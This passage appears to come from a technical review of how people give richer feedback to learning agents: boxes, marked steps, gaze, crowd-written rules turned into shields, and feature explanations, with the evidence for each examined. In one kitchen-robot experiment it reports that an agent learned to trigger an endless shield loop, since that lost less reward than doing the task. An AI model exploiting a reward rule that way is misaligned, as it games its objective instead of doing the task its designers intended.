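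Trainers gave an average of 2,405 labels when they didn't have to draw boxes. With boxes, they gave 2,026 explained labels in the same time, 16% fewer, but the agent did clearly better. Both counts come to more than one label a second, too fast for trainers to have drawn each box separately. Presumably the counts include every frame that a key press covered, and the tracking software supplied most of the boxes.

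This comparison accounts for the extra time that boxes take, but it had only three trainers and three runs. Enduro also suits the method very well, since software can find the cars and it is fairly obvious which ones matter. In a task where people had to think about what to box, the extra time could be much longer.

Neither set of experiments tested whether the boxes made the learned behaviour generalise correctly to new situations. The taxi game comes closest, because it places the passengers at random, so the agent has to recognise the right one instead of memorising a location. But the agent is trained and scored on the same kind of board.

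### Marking the moments behind a preference

In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) lets people mark important moments instead of drawing boxes on a frame. (Lampinen and colleagues' study has almost the same title but is unrelated.) The person watches two segments of up to 50 steps each, chooses the better one and marks the steps in both that were important for the choice. Karalus argues that this is easier than marking parts of the state, which for a robot may be a long list of sensor readings.

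The learner is a reward model, a network r̂ that predicts a reward for each step. As in ordinary preference learning, it should predict a larger total reward for the segment the person chose. Karalus then identifies which steps the model treats as important and trains it to agree with the person about them.

The model's importance scores come from gradients. A gradient measures how much the predicted reward would change if one of the inputs changed slightly. If x_t is the list of numbers that describes the state and action at step t, its score is

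ξ_t = Σⱼ | average over k of ∂r̂/∂xⱼ at (x_t + εₖ) |

The inner average is over 16 copies of the input, each with a little random noise εₖ added, because single gradients are erratic. The outer sum adds the sizes of the gradients for all inputs j, which gives one score per step.

The annotation loss compares these scores with the marks. It first converts each score ξ to a number below 1, σ(ξ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ξ)). A marked step adds −log σ(ξ) to the loss, and an unmarked step adds −log(1 − σ(ξ)). At a score of 2, a marked step adds 0.13 and an unmarked one 2.13. Minimising the loss therefore makes the predicted reward sensitive to its inputs at marked steps and insensitive to them at the others. Karalus softens the marks slightly so that the model doesn't have to match them exactly.

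A structural loss adds up all the scores, which keeps most of them small, on the assumption that people mark only a few steps. The total is

L = L_preference + 0.25 L_annotation + 0.23 L_structural

A high score means that the predicted reward is sensitive to its inputs at that step, not that the step is bad. If a car scrapes the van, the predicted reward may be very low during the collision but sensitive to its inputs only just before it. The method also doesn't control which input the reward is sensitive to, so a reward model could match a mark on the close pass by becoming sensitive to the van's colour.

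### What the simulated teacher marked

Karalus tested the method on Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, three simulated bodies that learn to move. Each agent trained for two million steps with up to 700 comparisons, and each condition had ten runs. The baseline was PEBBLE, the preference-learning method that Karalus extended. He tuned the shared settings on the baseline alone, which if anything favours the baseline.

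No people took part. A program chose between segments by the true reward. To pick the important steps, Karalus took an agent that had already learned the task and used integrated gradients to find which inputs most affected its output. The marked steps were therefore the ones that mattered for a trained agent's actions, which may not be the ones that made one segment better than the other. A person would probably mark the moment when the walker stumbled.

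The simulated marks also came from one network's gradients, and the learner then had to match them with its own gradients. That could make them easier to learn from than human marks, although the experiments don't test this.

With a teacher that answered every comparison correctly, the average score was higher with marks than without them in all three tasks, but only the Hopper result is conclusive because the confidence intervals overlapped in Walker and HalfCheetah. Both methods eventually reached the same score, so the benefit is faster learning. With the imperfect teachers from *B-Pref*, the marks significantly sped up learning in quite a few cases and did not slow it in the others. However, Karalus does not describe any errors in the marked steps.

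### Naming a better action or state

Karalus and Lindner's counterfactuals helped more when they named a better action than when they named a better state, but an earlier version of the work, *Accelerating the Convergence of Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), gave no clear ranking. That version added each counterfactual to the training data as another example. After ten episodes of landing a spacecraft, the average score was −295 with plain judgements, −108 with better actions and 41 with better states. In the grid task, however, better actions worked best.

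Naming actions could also make agents perform worse when the feedback was unreliable. When half of the feedback was random, agents in the task with the underpowered car in a valley scored −179 after 20 episodes with named actions and −111 without them. Karalus and Lindner suspect that the simpler learner they used for this task caused the difference, but they leave the question open.

### Changing the data or constraining the model

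EXPAND changes the data, and Karalus constrains the model's gradients. For very small changes these are nearly the same thing. If δ is a small change to the state, then

Q(s + δ, a) − Q(s, a) ≈ δ · ∇Q(s, a)

where ∇Q is the gradient with respect to the state. A penalty on how much the values move is then also a penalty on the gradient in that direction.

Blurring is usually a large change, however, and for large changes a gradient penalty and training on blurred copies can have different effects. A network's output can be nearly constant under small changes to a training frame and still change considerably when a distant car disappears. A gradient penalty would miss this, but a blurred copy could reveal it. Blurred copies only train the network to ignore blur, though, so it may still respond to a new, sharp background.

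EXPAND runs the network on five extra images for each judged state. Karalus's method computes gradients and then trains on them, but it works for any kind of input, including joint angles, which have no obvious equivalent of a blur. Both methods treat whatever the person left unmarked as irrelevant. If a trainer boxes the car ahead and overlooks a pedestrian, EXPAND trains the agent to choose the same way whether or not it can see the pedestrian clearly.

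In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, and add labels for their reasons. The reward model learns to predict those labels as well as the reward, a method that needs neither altered images nor gradients. Predicting the labels should encourage the model to represent the reasons internally, though it could predict them correctly and still base the reward on something else.

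In the EXPAND experiments, changing the data won easily, since Attention-Align learned nothing useful. Guan and colleagues suggest that the goal of matching a person's attention conflicts with the goal of collecting reward, and that reinforcement learning is too unstable to cope with both. (Attention-Align uses the output of an attention module, so this wasn't a test of Karalus's gradients.)

More recent results suggest the opposite, at least for agents that learn by copying demonstrations. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes and driving in a simulator. Their method trains the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image where the person looked. They compared it with an older method that makes two blurred copies of each frame. The first copy keeps the looked-at area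 sharp, and the second keeps the rest sharp. The older method then trains the network to treat the original frame as more like the first copy than the second.

Matching the gaze directly raised the average score by 13.0% over plain copying, while the method with blurred copies raised it by 1.3%. In a harder version, the training images also showed an icon of the player's previous action, which can lead the network to repeat that action and ignore the game. In that version, the gains were 27.1% and 0.6%. Matching the gaze directly beat plain copying in 12 of the 15 games in the ordinary version and in 14 in the harder one.

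The harder version tests whether marks steer a learner away from a false cue, which EXPAND's tasks don't test. The evidence here is fairly good, but it is too early to conclude that constraining the model is better in general. The blurring method differs from EXPAND, and copying from a fixed set of demonstrations is more stable than reinforcement learning. Also, in both studies the method that performed best was the authors' own.

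### Marks from eye trackers, clicks and software

Recording gaze takes no extra effort from the person beyond using the eye tracker, but it shows where a competent player looked while playing well, not what someone found wrong with an agent's behaviour. Most recent work on marked regions has the same limitation, so it supports the idea behind EXPAND more than it supports using EXPAND to correct bad behaviour.

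Whether marks help can depend on how the agent receives them. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) asked people to click on the relevant pixels in a few images, then trained a network to mark such pixels in other images. In four simulated robot tasks, an agent that saw only the camera image succeeded 46% of the time. Adding the marks to the image as an extra channel raised this to 58%. Using them to mask out irrelevant parts of the image lowered it to 36%, perhaps because the masked images looked too much alike.

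Masking also gave mixed results in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Agents that saw only the objects relevant to human players did better than ordinary agents in three Atari games, about the same in one and slightly worse in two, with three runs each. These results and the poor results of Ex-AGIL suggest that hiding the background from the agent altogether is risky. EXPAND avoids this problem because the agent always plays with the full image and only the extra training copies are blurry.

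Software can now also do much of the marking. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to pick out the objects in demonstrations that mattered for each action. In a driving simulator, agents trained with these marks scored 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for plain copying. They also scored about two points higher than the best method that used human gaze, but the standard errors were 3.9 and 2.8, so the two methods are better treated as tied.

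Gong and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to lift a carrot and pull a pot. Over 40 attempts, it succeeded 28 times when trained with the marks and 8 times when trained without them. The difference was largest with irrelevant objects in the background, where it succeeded 13 times in 20 attempts with the marks and once without them.

These results make the human boxes in EXPAND look less necessary than they did in 2021. A program can be told to look for things everyone agrees matter to a driver, such as a stop sign. But when a passenger dislikes lane changes on an empty road, nothing in the image shows what they object to. Gong and colleagues' system also selects what to mark as important from the first frame of each stretch of video, so it can miss a pedestrian who steps into the road a moment later.

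### Marked steps in the logs of language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 collect marked moments from language model agents that carry out long computer tasks, such as fixing software or searching the web. Each trajectory is a log of actions and results, in which trained annotators mark the step where the run went wrong. Most of these marks are used to test or build fault-finding tools, but they also show how reliably people can do what Karalus asks of them.

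Annotators often disagree about which step was the decisive mistake. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each looked for that step in 110 failed attempts at software tasks. In 24 of the attempts, all three chose different steps, and the researchers left these out of their experiments. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports much better agreement, with Cohen's kappa (which corrects for agreement by chance) between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the label. However, a language model had drafted the annotations before two people checked them, and working from the same draft could have made their answers more similar.

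Even a careful annotator may have to choose between the step that caused a failure and the first step at which the failure became visible. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has annotators mark both. A person watching an agent is likely to point at the visible one. If that mark were used in Karalus's method, the reward model would become sensitive at that step and insensitive at the step where the agent made its mistake.

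One remedy for imprecise timing is to accept a range. Annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026) mark a critical step with a span of acceptable steps around it, and write an instruction for repairing the run from there. EXPAND's 1.8-second window similarly allows for imprecise timing. Karalus's annotation loss, apart from its slight softening, counts a mark one step late as an error.

Another difficulty is that there are usually far more good steps than bad ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes how to train a model to find faulty steps without letting it call every step correct. On a failed run, its reward is

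r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

where R_c measures how well the model leaves correct steps alone and R_i how well it catches real mistakes. Because the two are multiplied, a model that marks nothing gets no credit for its steps, and neither does one that marks everything.

Karalus's annotation loss has no such safeguard. If a person marks one step in a segment of 50, a reward model that scores every step zero has a loss of about 34.7 for that segment. Raising the marked step's score to 2 lowers the loss by less than 2%, and the structural loss pushes the score back down. The preference loss stops the model from giving every step the same score, but it does not depend on which step the person marked.

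## A crowd study of rules written after robot failures

A mark on an image or a moment shows the agent where the trouble was, while a written rule can also tell it what to do differently. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) asked people with little programming experience to write rules for a simulated kitchen robot that had failed at its task. Unlike in the ITERS experiments, people wrote the rules, and each rule directly affected the robot's choice of action instead of becoming a penalty.

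### Three failures and three corrections

The robot learns its task in one kitchen and then works in another, where something is different. When an action fails, the robot asks for help. People see a picture of the kitchen, a list of the actions so far and a message naming the failed action. Nobody has to watch the robot while it works, a practical advantage over methods that need someone to review recordings.

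The study had three tasks. In the salad task, the sliced tomato is gone and only whole tomatoes are left. In the cake task, the wheat flour has run out, but almond flour is available. In the coffee task, the new kitchen has a patch of carpet, and the robot gets stuck on it.

Each failure needs a different correction. For the salad, the robot should refine its action by fetching a whole tomato and chopping it. For the cake, it should substitute one item for another. For the coffee, it should treat moving onto carpet as forbidden. The carpet rule only states what was wrong, while the other two combine a condition ("if there are no slices") with a correction ("chop a tomato").

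### From a rule to a shield

Van Waveren and colleagues use a different shield for each correction, either to block the robot's chosen action or to replace it. In their notation, δ(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, and S_desired is the set of all states except failure states.

The shield that refines an action is

refine(a) = a if δ(s, a) is in S_desired, and c(s, a) otherwise

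where c(s, a) is the action or sequence of actions that the person suggested. The robot does what it chose unless that would lead to a failure, in which case it follows the suggestion.

To substitute an item, let a⟨p⟩ be an action performed on item p, such as fetching wheat flour, and let q be the alternative. The shield is

alt(a⟨p⟩) = a⟨p⟩ if p is in the kitchen, and a⟨q⟩ otherwise.

The shield that forbids actions shortens the list from which the robot chooses:

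A_allowed(s) = {a ∈ A | δ(s, a) ∈ S_desired}

where A is the full set of actions. What remains is every action that does not lead straight to a failure. The robot then trains again in the new kitchen with the shields in place, because its old plan may no longer be the best one.

Shields usually take more work than this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on a shielding tool, explains that the technique assumes a model of the environment and takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering to apply. Van Waveren and colleagues avoid much of this by checking only the states the robot visits. However, their formulas cover only the next step. That is enough for a carpet, but a one-step shield might not stop a car from speeding up until it was going too fast to stop and had no safe action left.

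### Who understood the failures and who could repair them

The researchers first tested the study on 18 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The carpet failure was hard to understand from a still picture, so they added an animation of the robot getting stuck. They also added two example rules: open a door if it is closed, and never leave Wi-Fi range.

The main study had 28 participants from the same marketplace. They rated their programming experience at 1.89 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (advanced). Everyone did all three tasks, which took 28 minutes on average. For each task, they explained in their own words why the robot had failed and then wrote a general rule to prevent this type of failure. Two of the researchers judged the answers, agreeing on 94% of the explanations and 98% of the rules.

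| Task | Correction needed | Understood the failure | Wrote a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Refine an action | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | Substitute an item | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | Forbid an action | 82% | 61% |

The paper's discussion gives an average repair success rate of 67%, but the figures for the three tasks average 64% and are safer to use.

Seventeen people understood all three failures and two understood none. The gap between understanding a failure and writing a correct rule was widest for the coffee, where at least six people did only the first. Finding the cause and stating a general rule seem to be separate skills, so a method that needs only the cause could use answers from more people.

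These are good results for people with no training, although the failures were easy. Each had a single visible cause, and the Wi-Fi example has the same form as the carpet rule. The participants also tried to build their rules from visual programming blocks, but even those whose written answers were correct struggled, so ordinary language looks like the better way to collect rules. Someone then has to turn the sentences into shields, and in this study the researchers did it themselves.

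### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

About a third of the rules were wrong, so a robot that relied on a crowd would need a way to reject them. Van Waveren and colleagues tried comparing the wording of the answers. They corrected the spelling, counted how often each word appeared in each answer and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. The similarity is 0 when two answers have no words in common and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar answers.

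The method sorted 52 of the 55 correct answers correctly, but only 18 of the 29 incorrect ones. (The task percentages imply 54 correct answers, so one of the counts is slightly off.) The paper summarises this as 83% sorted correctly, which obscures the more important result that 11 wrong rules would pass. Wrong rules would make up 17% of the accepted rules, about half their 35% share before sorting.

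The method relies on correct answers resembling one another and incorrect answers differing from them. This was broadly true, but in the coffee task the incorrect answers were about as similar to the correct ones (0.38 on average) as to each other (0.39). Some people had copied parts of the instructions, and their answers formed separate clusters.

Counting shared words can also miss a mistake in a single word. "Fetch almond flour" and "fetch wheat flour" have a similarity of 0.67, although the first is the repair and the second is the action that failed. "Fetch almond flour" and "use an alternative flour" have a similarity of only 0.29, even though both are correct.

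The researchers suggest majority voting as another filter. If each person has a 61% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 66% of the time and a majority of five about 70%. Choosing the most common answer should do better, since wrong answers tend to differ from each other. It would still fail when many people misread the picture in the same way.

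A simpler check, rejecting any answer that the robot can't carry out, might remove more of the bad rules. In each task, only one incorrect answer used actions that the robot could perform, so the other 26 could not have become shields. But the check might also reject "use an alternative flour", a correct answer that doesn't say which flour. And as van Waveren and colleagues point out, an unavailable action may be one that the robot ought to have.

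### Retraining with correct rules

The retraining used small grid kitchens and a learner that kept a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. The robot lost 0.04 points for every step and gained points for a correct delivery. If a shield replaced one action with a sequence of actions, the sequence counted as one step.

With the correct shield, the robot learned the new salad task 30% faster on average than without a shield, and had fewer bad outcomes while learning. It learned the cake task in 104 episodes on average, while the robot without a shield had not reliably learned it after 500. We would expect a large difference here, because the shield replaces every attempt to fetch wheat flour with fetching almond flour, which is most of the solution.

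The coffee task gives a more useful comparison. The robot with a shield learned in 24 episodes on average, while the robot without one never learned, because being stuck on the carpet carried no special penalty. The researchers then replaced the shield with an extra penalty of 1 point for moving onto carpet, which is close to a bare "bad" at every visit. That robot did learn, but it needed about 30 episodes, 25% more than the robot with the shield, and improved less steadily.

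So once the robot received a clear signal that the carpet was bad, the rule saved only about six episodes. The difference could matter more in a real kitchen, because a robot that learns from penalties has to get stuck several times, perhaps with someone freeing it each time, while the shield keeps it off the carpet from the start.

### What wrong rules did

Van Waveren and colleagues also built shields from the three incorrect answers that the robot could carry out, one for each task.

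In the salad task, the wrong rule was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There was still no slice, so the shield activated again with the same correction, creating an endless loop. Triggering the shield counted as one step and ended the episode, so the robot lost less reward than it would have by exploring for many steps. It therefore learned to trigger the loop instead of making the salad. A large penalty for using the correction prevented this, but choosing that penalty required an expert, and the method was meant to avoid needing one.

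The wrong rule for the cake was to fetch a bowl, fresh eggs and wheat flour, and it produced the same kind of endless loop. Both rules describe the recipe reasonably but don't account for the missing ingredient.

The wrong rule for the coffee was to move one tile down, one right and one up. After following it once, the robot was facing the carpet again, so the shield repeated the moves and the robot reached the delivery point. This robot learned faster than all the other versions and collected more reward than the one with the correct rule. Part of its advantage came from how steps were counted. Six ordinary moves would have lost it 0.24 points, but these six counted as a single step.

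The detour works only in that room. In a larger kitchen, the same moves could take the robot further from its goal, whereas a rule against moving onto carpet applies anywhere. A developer who compared the two rules by reward in the kitchen where the failure happened would have wrongly picked the detour.

The paper suggests counting how many times in a row a shield intervenes, which would catch the endless loops. The count would be less likely to catch the detour, where the shield intervened only twice. The paper also suggests testing each rule in several different kitchens, which would work better and also show whether a correction applies in the right places.

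### A moral judge written as a program

A program can supply rules without any of these mistakes if its author gets the rules right. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that learns moral rules from a "moral judge". Their example is a robot that has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People wander about and may stand on the bridge or fall into the water.

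The agent's rules have the form X → φ, which means that fact X is a reason to do φ. If a person is drowning, the agent should rescue them. If a person is on the bridge, it should wait. When the agent breaks an obligation, the judge reports the obligation and the reason for it:

MoralJudge(s, l(s), a) = (φ, X)

where l(s) is the list of morally relevant facts in state s. In words, this might be "you should have rescued that person, because they were drowning". The agent adds the rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it had followed instead. It then builds a shield that allows only actions compatible with its obligations.

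The ranking resolves conflicts between actions. These conflicts don't come up in the kitchen, where each failure has one remedy. But if one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, the agent can't both rescue the first and wait for the second. Without a ranking, it chooses at random. Once the judge has told it that it should have made the rescue, it puts rescuing first in similar cases.

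Baum and colleagues write that this kind of criticism comes naturally to people. The crowd study gives some support for this, since most participants could name the cause of a failure. But people can contradict themselves and each other, so Baum and colleagues planned to use a hand-coded judge in a first version because it would always be consistent. Their 2024 paper contains no experiments. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which develops the idea further, also allows a rule-based module to be the judge during development and testing.

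The published procedure adds rankings but never removes any. This weakness doesn't show when the judge is consistent, but it would matter with people. If one person puts rescuing first and another puts waiting first, each rule ends up ranked above the other. Taken literally, the paper's definitions then make the two rules cancel each other, so the agent has no obligation in exactly the case that people disagreed about.

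### Translating people's rules with language models

Language models might now do the translation that van Waveren and colleagues did by hand. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes language models as the most common way to translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. G means "always", F means "at some point" and ¬ means "not", so "never step on the carpet" is G(¬carpet). Their accuracy depends a good deal on who wrote the rules and what counts as a correct translation.

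The rules most like those in the crowd study come from *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with an AI assistant and wrote rules that the plan must never break. A small language model translated these rules into temporal logic, and a program called a model checker tested the plans against them. *U-Define* reports an accuracy of 83.12% on 36 of the participants' rules.

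This figure measures how similar the model's formulas were to the researchers' own, character by character, not the share of translations that were correct. By that measure, G(carpet) is 90% similar to G(¬carpet), although it means the opposite.

The researchers listed 21 errors in the model's 36 translations. In 13 cases the model used the wrong name for an action or object, in four it added needless detail to a name, and in four it left out part of the logic. If each error was in a different rule, only 15 translations had no errors. Many of the wrong names were small differences in wording that software could probably fix, and without all 13 the similarity would rise to 94.32%. Missing logic is more serious. For example, one rule said the cook must get a snack during cooking, but the model translated it as F(snack_given), which a snack after dinner would also satisfy.

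Higher figures come from narrower tests. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) tested the language model GPT-4o on 12 safety instructions for a mobile robot, five times each. It produced the right constraint in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. It only had to fill in five fields: the type of rule, the object, a distance and two speed limits. The translator in *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) also asks for help when it is unsure. With a target of 99% correct, it achieved 99.24% and needed help in 4% of cases. The researchers took the test instructions from the same collection they had used to calibrate it.

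Much of the difficulty is in connecting people's words to things the robot knows about. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested this separately from the logic in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*. When placeholders replaced the objects and actions, the best system translated every sentence correctly in all three of their simulated settings. When it also had to identify the objects and actions, such as matching "glass for alcoholic beverage" to the item listed as a wine glass, its accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%.

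Even those figures may be too high, because they are almost identical to the results of an easier test, in which a formula only had to give the right verdict on one run that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. On the other hand, the tests used small language models that newer ones have since surpassed. The sentences came from templates, and a rule like "Use an alternative flour" would be harder because the system would have to know which flours were in the kitchen and which would work as substitutes.

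Mistakes in the logic also persist. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that language models handled many requirements well after seeing only a few examples, but often reversed the if-then in one requirement. Another requirement stated that the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen, and the models often translated only half of it.

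One safeguard is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and ask the person to confirm it. U-Define and its predecessor, described in *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), both do this, but it won't catch every error. One example in the *VeriPlan* paper is meant to make a robot clean until it has finished or its battery is dead, but the printed formula has the robot clean until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead. A language model translating this formula back into words could easily give the intended meaning instead, and the user would approve a rule that the formula does not express.

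People may not forgive such errors easily. In the *U-Define* study, six of the 12 everyday users said they were more frustrated when the system misread a strict rule or missed a violation, and one called a rule that the system repeatedly failed to check "a deal breaker". These systems check plans or filter a robot's movements. None of the translation studies automatically turns a rule written after a failure into a shield and retrains the agent with it.

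## User studies in which people choose or are told the relevant feature

About a third of the rules in the kitchen robot study were wrong, and someone still had to translate the correct ones. Asking people to pick the feature that mattered from a list is less demanding. The system already measures every feature on the list, so it can match the answer to a measurement. ITERS's feature explanations rely on a similar list, but a program chose from it.

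### Asking which feature decided a comparison

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car how a particular person wanted it to drive. The person watched two drives in the same traffic, picked the better one, and said which feature most influenced the choice.

The reward is a weighted sum of features,

r(x, u) = θ₁φ₁(x, u) + θ₂φ₂(x, u) + …

where x is the state, u the action, φᵢ the measured value of feature i and θᵢ its weight. There are seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and reversing. The system has to learn the weights. It holds a probability for every candidate set of weights and updates it after each answer:

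new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × P(answer | θ)

For the choice between drives, P(answer | θ) has the same form as the imperfect teacher in *B-Pref*. For the reason, it is

P(f | θ) = exp(β|θ_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β|θᵢ ΔΦᵢ|)

where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two drives in feature f and β sets how reliably the person answers. People should therefore tend to name the feature with the largest product of weight and difference. Someone who cares a lot about speed may not mention it if both cars went equally fast.

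The formula as first printed keeps the sign of the weight, so it can understate the chance that a person will name a feature they dislike. Suppose lane changes have a weight of −0.8 and distance to other cars has a weight of 0.2, the two drives differ by 2 on each feature, and β is 1. The printed formula gives a 12% chance that the person will name lane changes, while the version above gives 77%. Basu and colleagues take the absolute value of the whole product when they estimate β from people's answers, so they probably meant to do the same in the printed formula.

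### A two-feature example

Suppose the system considers only two features, distance to other cars and lane-keeping, and two candidate sets of weights, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). It starts by giving each set a 50% probability. Drive A scores 2 points higher than drive B on both features, and the person prefers A.

Under either candidate, A's total reward is 2 points higher, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2. The comparison therefore leaves the belief at 50%. Then the person says that the distance to other cars was the reason. With β = 1, the probability of that answer under the first candidate is

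exp(1.6) / (exp(1.6) + exp(0.4)) = 0.77

and under the second it is 0.23. The belief in the first candidate rises to 77%, and the same answer about another such pair would take it to 92%. With β = 2.5, the value in most of the simulations with imperfect users, a single answer takes it to 95%.

A high β speeds up learning but gives more weight to mistakes. In the simulations, the method did about as well as comparisons alone when the feature answers were random, and improved steadily as the answers became more accurate.

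### Simulated users and ten real drivers

Basu and colleagues simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 queries. Adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones, whether the answers were perfect or noisy.

Letting simulated users skip the question when no feature stood out also helped. For one set of true weights, the probability assigned to weights near the true ones after 40 queries rose from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the system also tried to predict skips when choosing its next query, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected a better model of the user to help, and suspect that the model interacted badly with their criterion for choosing queries.

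In a small pilot with real people, participants chose between drives much more consistently when they also had to name a feature, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two drives whose rewards differ by 0.5, that means picking the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Some of this difference may come from the queries, because the system with the feature question chose pairs that differed in only a few features and were probably easier to compare.

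Ten students with at least a year's driving experience took part in the main study. Each answered 20 queries with the feature question and 20 without it, and the system learned one reward from each set. They then compared the best drive under each reward in ten new traffic situations. They preferred the drive based on the reward learned with feature answers 74% of the time. They also rated the driving under that reward significantly higher on all four questions, including whether they would like to ride in the car.

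This is good evidence because the participants judged the result by their own taste. However, the two methods were given the same number of queries but not the same number of answers. The better method had up to 40 answers from each person, and the other had 20. The study also had no condition in which people made the easier comparisons without naming a feature, so it is unclear how much the feature answers themselves contributed.

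### Accepting or rejecting the agent's own explanation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed a method called REVEALE in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023). The agent explains its learned reward, and a person, called the tester, checks the explanation.

In one example, a car learns from recordings in which dogs always cross the road with people. Several reward functions fit the recordings equally well, including one that rewards stopping for people with dogs and another that rewards stopping for people or dogs. If the car learns the wrong one, it might not stop for a dog crossing alone.

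The tester picks a state from the recordings and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent gives the reward and a number for how strongly each feature affects it. A low number for "dog" exposes the problem, even though no recording shows a dog alone. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent presents one from another candidate reward function, and the tester chooses whichever is closer to the correct reasoning. The agent then updates its reward, and the tests repeat until the tester accepts every explanation.

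If the tester prefers explanation e₁ to e₂, a reward function R remains possible only if

D(e₁, e_R) < D(e₂, e_R)

where e_R is the explanation that R would produce and D measures how different two explanations are. For a linear reward and randomly generated pairs, each choice rules out half of the remaining possibilities on average. Removing x% of them takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) choices, or about seven for 99%. The experiments used many more: 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for rewards learned by a neural network.

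The calculation assumes that the tester is always right. In the linear version, a reward function that conflicts with even one choice gets a probability of zero, so a single wrong click could permanently rule out the intended reward. In Basu and colleagues' method, a wrong answer only makes the intended reward less likely.

The tester can also enter the correct numbers. For a linear reward, these are the weights, so one answer determines the whole reward function, but someone who could supply them could have written the function directly.

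Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains, each with ambiguous training data. The table gives results in new situations for an ordinary method that learns only from ranked trajectories and for REVEALE with choices between explanations.

| Domain | Ambiguity in the training data | Average result with REVEALE |
|---|---|---|
| Water World | Water is always in the same places | Matches the true reward |
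| Dog Walk | Dogs appear only with people | Loss falls from 4.19 to 2.01 (true reward: 2.00) |
| Lava Land | There is never any lava | Loss falls from 7.72 to 2.50 (true reward: 2.50) |
| AVNav (route planning) | Roads with good mobile reception also have more accidents | Loss falls from 6.20 to 4.41 (true reward: 3.58) |
| Coin Rush | Coins and enemies have fixed colours | Gain rises from 0 to 29.11 (true reward: 29.34) |

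More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, because the ordinary method's accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 ranked pairs of trajectories with linear rewards and 1,024 with neural networks.

These results are for explanations with a plus or minus sign on each number. In Dog Walk, explanations that gave only the size of each feature's effect raised the average loss to 15.6, far higher than with no explanations. The agent learned that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them.

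The paper has no human participants. Each result is an average over 60 random seeds, and the tester's answers were evidently computed from the true reward. An earlier workshop version, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, gave the tester's job to the person who had demonstrated the task. The later version requires only someone who can tell which feature makes a state good or bad. The experiments don't test whether people can reliably compare two lists of feature weights, or do so for 256 pairs.

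### Learning from what a person leaves out

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also treat the features a person doesn't mention as evidence. If someone says they prefer one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, the researchers assume that its weight didn't matter to that person.

In one part of their method, people give a preference on each feature, such as whether mushroom A or B has the better colour, so the answer includes the direction that was missing in Dog Walk. In the other, people say which features were important, and the system creates new comparisons by swapping the values of the remaining features between the two options. For example, if a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and names only the first number, the system swaps the second numbers and adds a comparison of (0, 2) with (10, 1), with the first option still preferred. If two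 mushrooms differ in six features and the person names one, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 new comparisons.

Peng and colleagues swap only values that appeared in the original pair. One could go further by assuming that the unmentioned features never matter to this person and giving them any possible value.

Even the cautious version can produce a wrong label if the person names only the main reason. Suppose four features have weights of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and A beats B by one point on each. The person prefers A and names the first feature. After the other three are swapped between A and B, A still leads by 1 on the first feature but trails by 1.2 on the rest, so the person would now prefer B. The new example is still labelled as a preference for A. It is therefore important to ask for every feature that mattered, whereas Basu and colleagues ask only for the most important one.

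The user study had 36 participants from Prolific, an online research platform, in three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared every feature, and the last did both and described which features mattered. Each person answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions. The reward learned from the last group's answers was more accurate for the same number of queries, especially when only a few of the six features mattered.

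The experimenters gave participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. The participants therefore gave real explanations, but of someone else's preferences. People may find it easier to identify a relevant feature from a formula than to work out why they dislike something.

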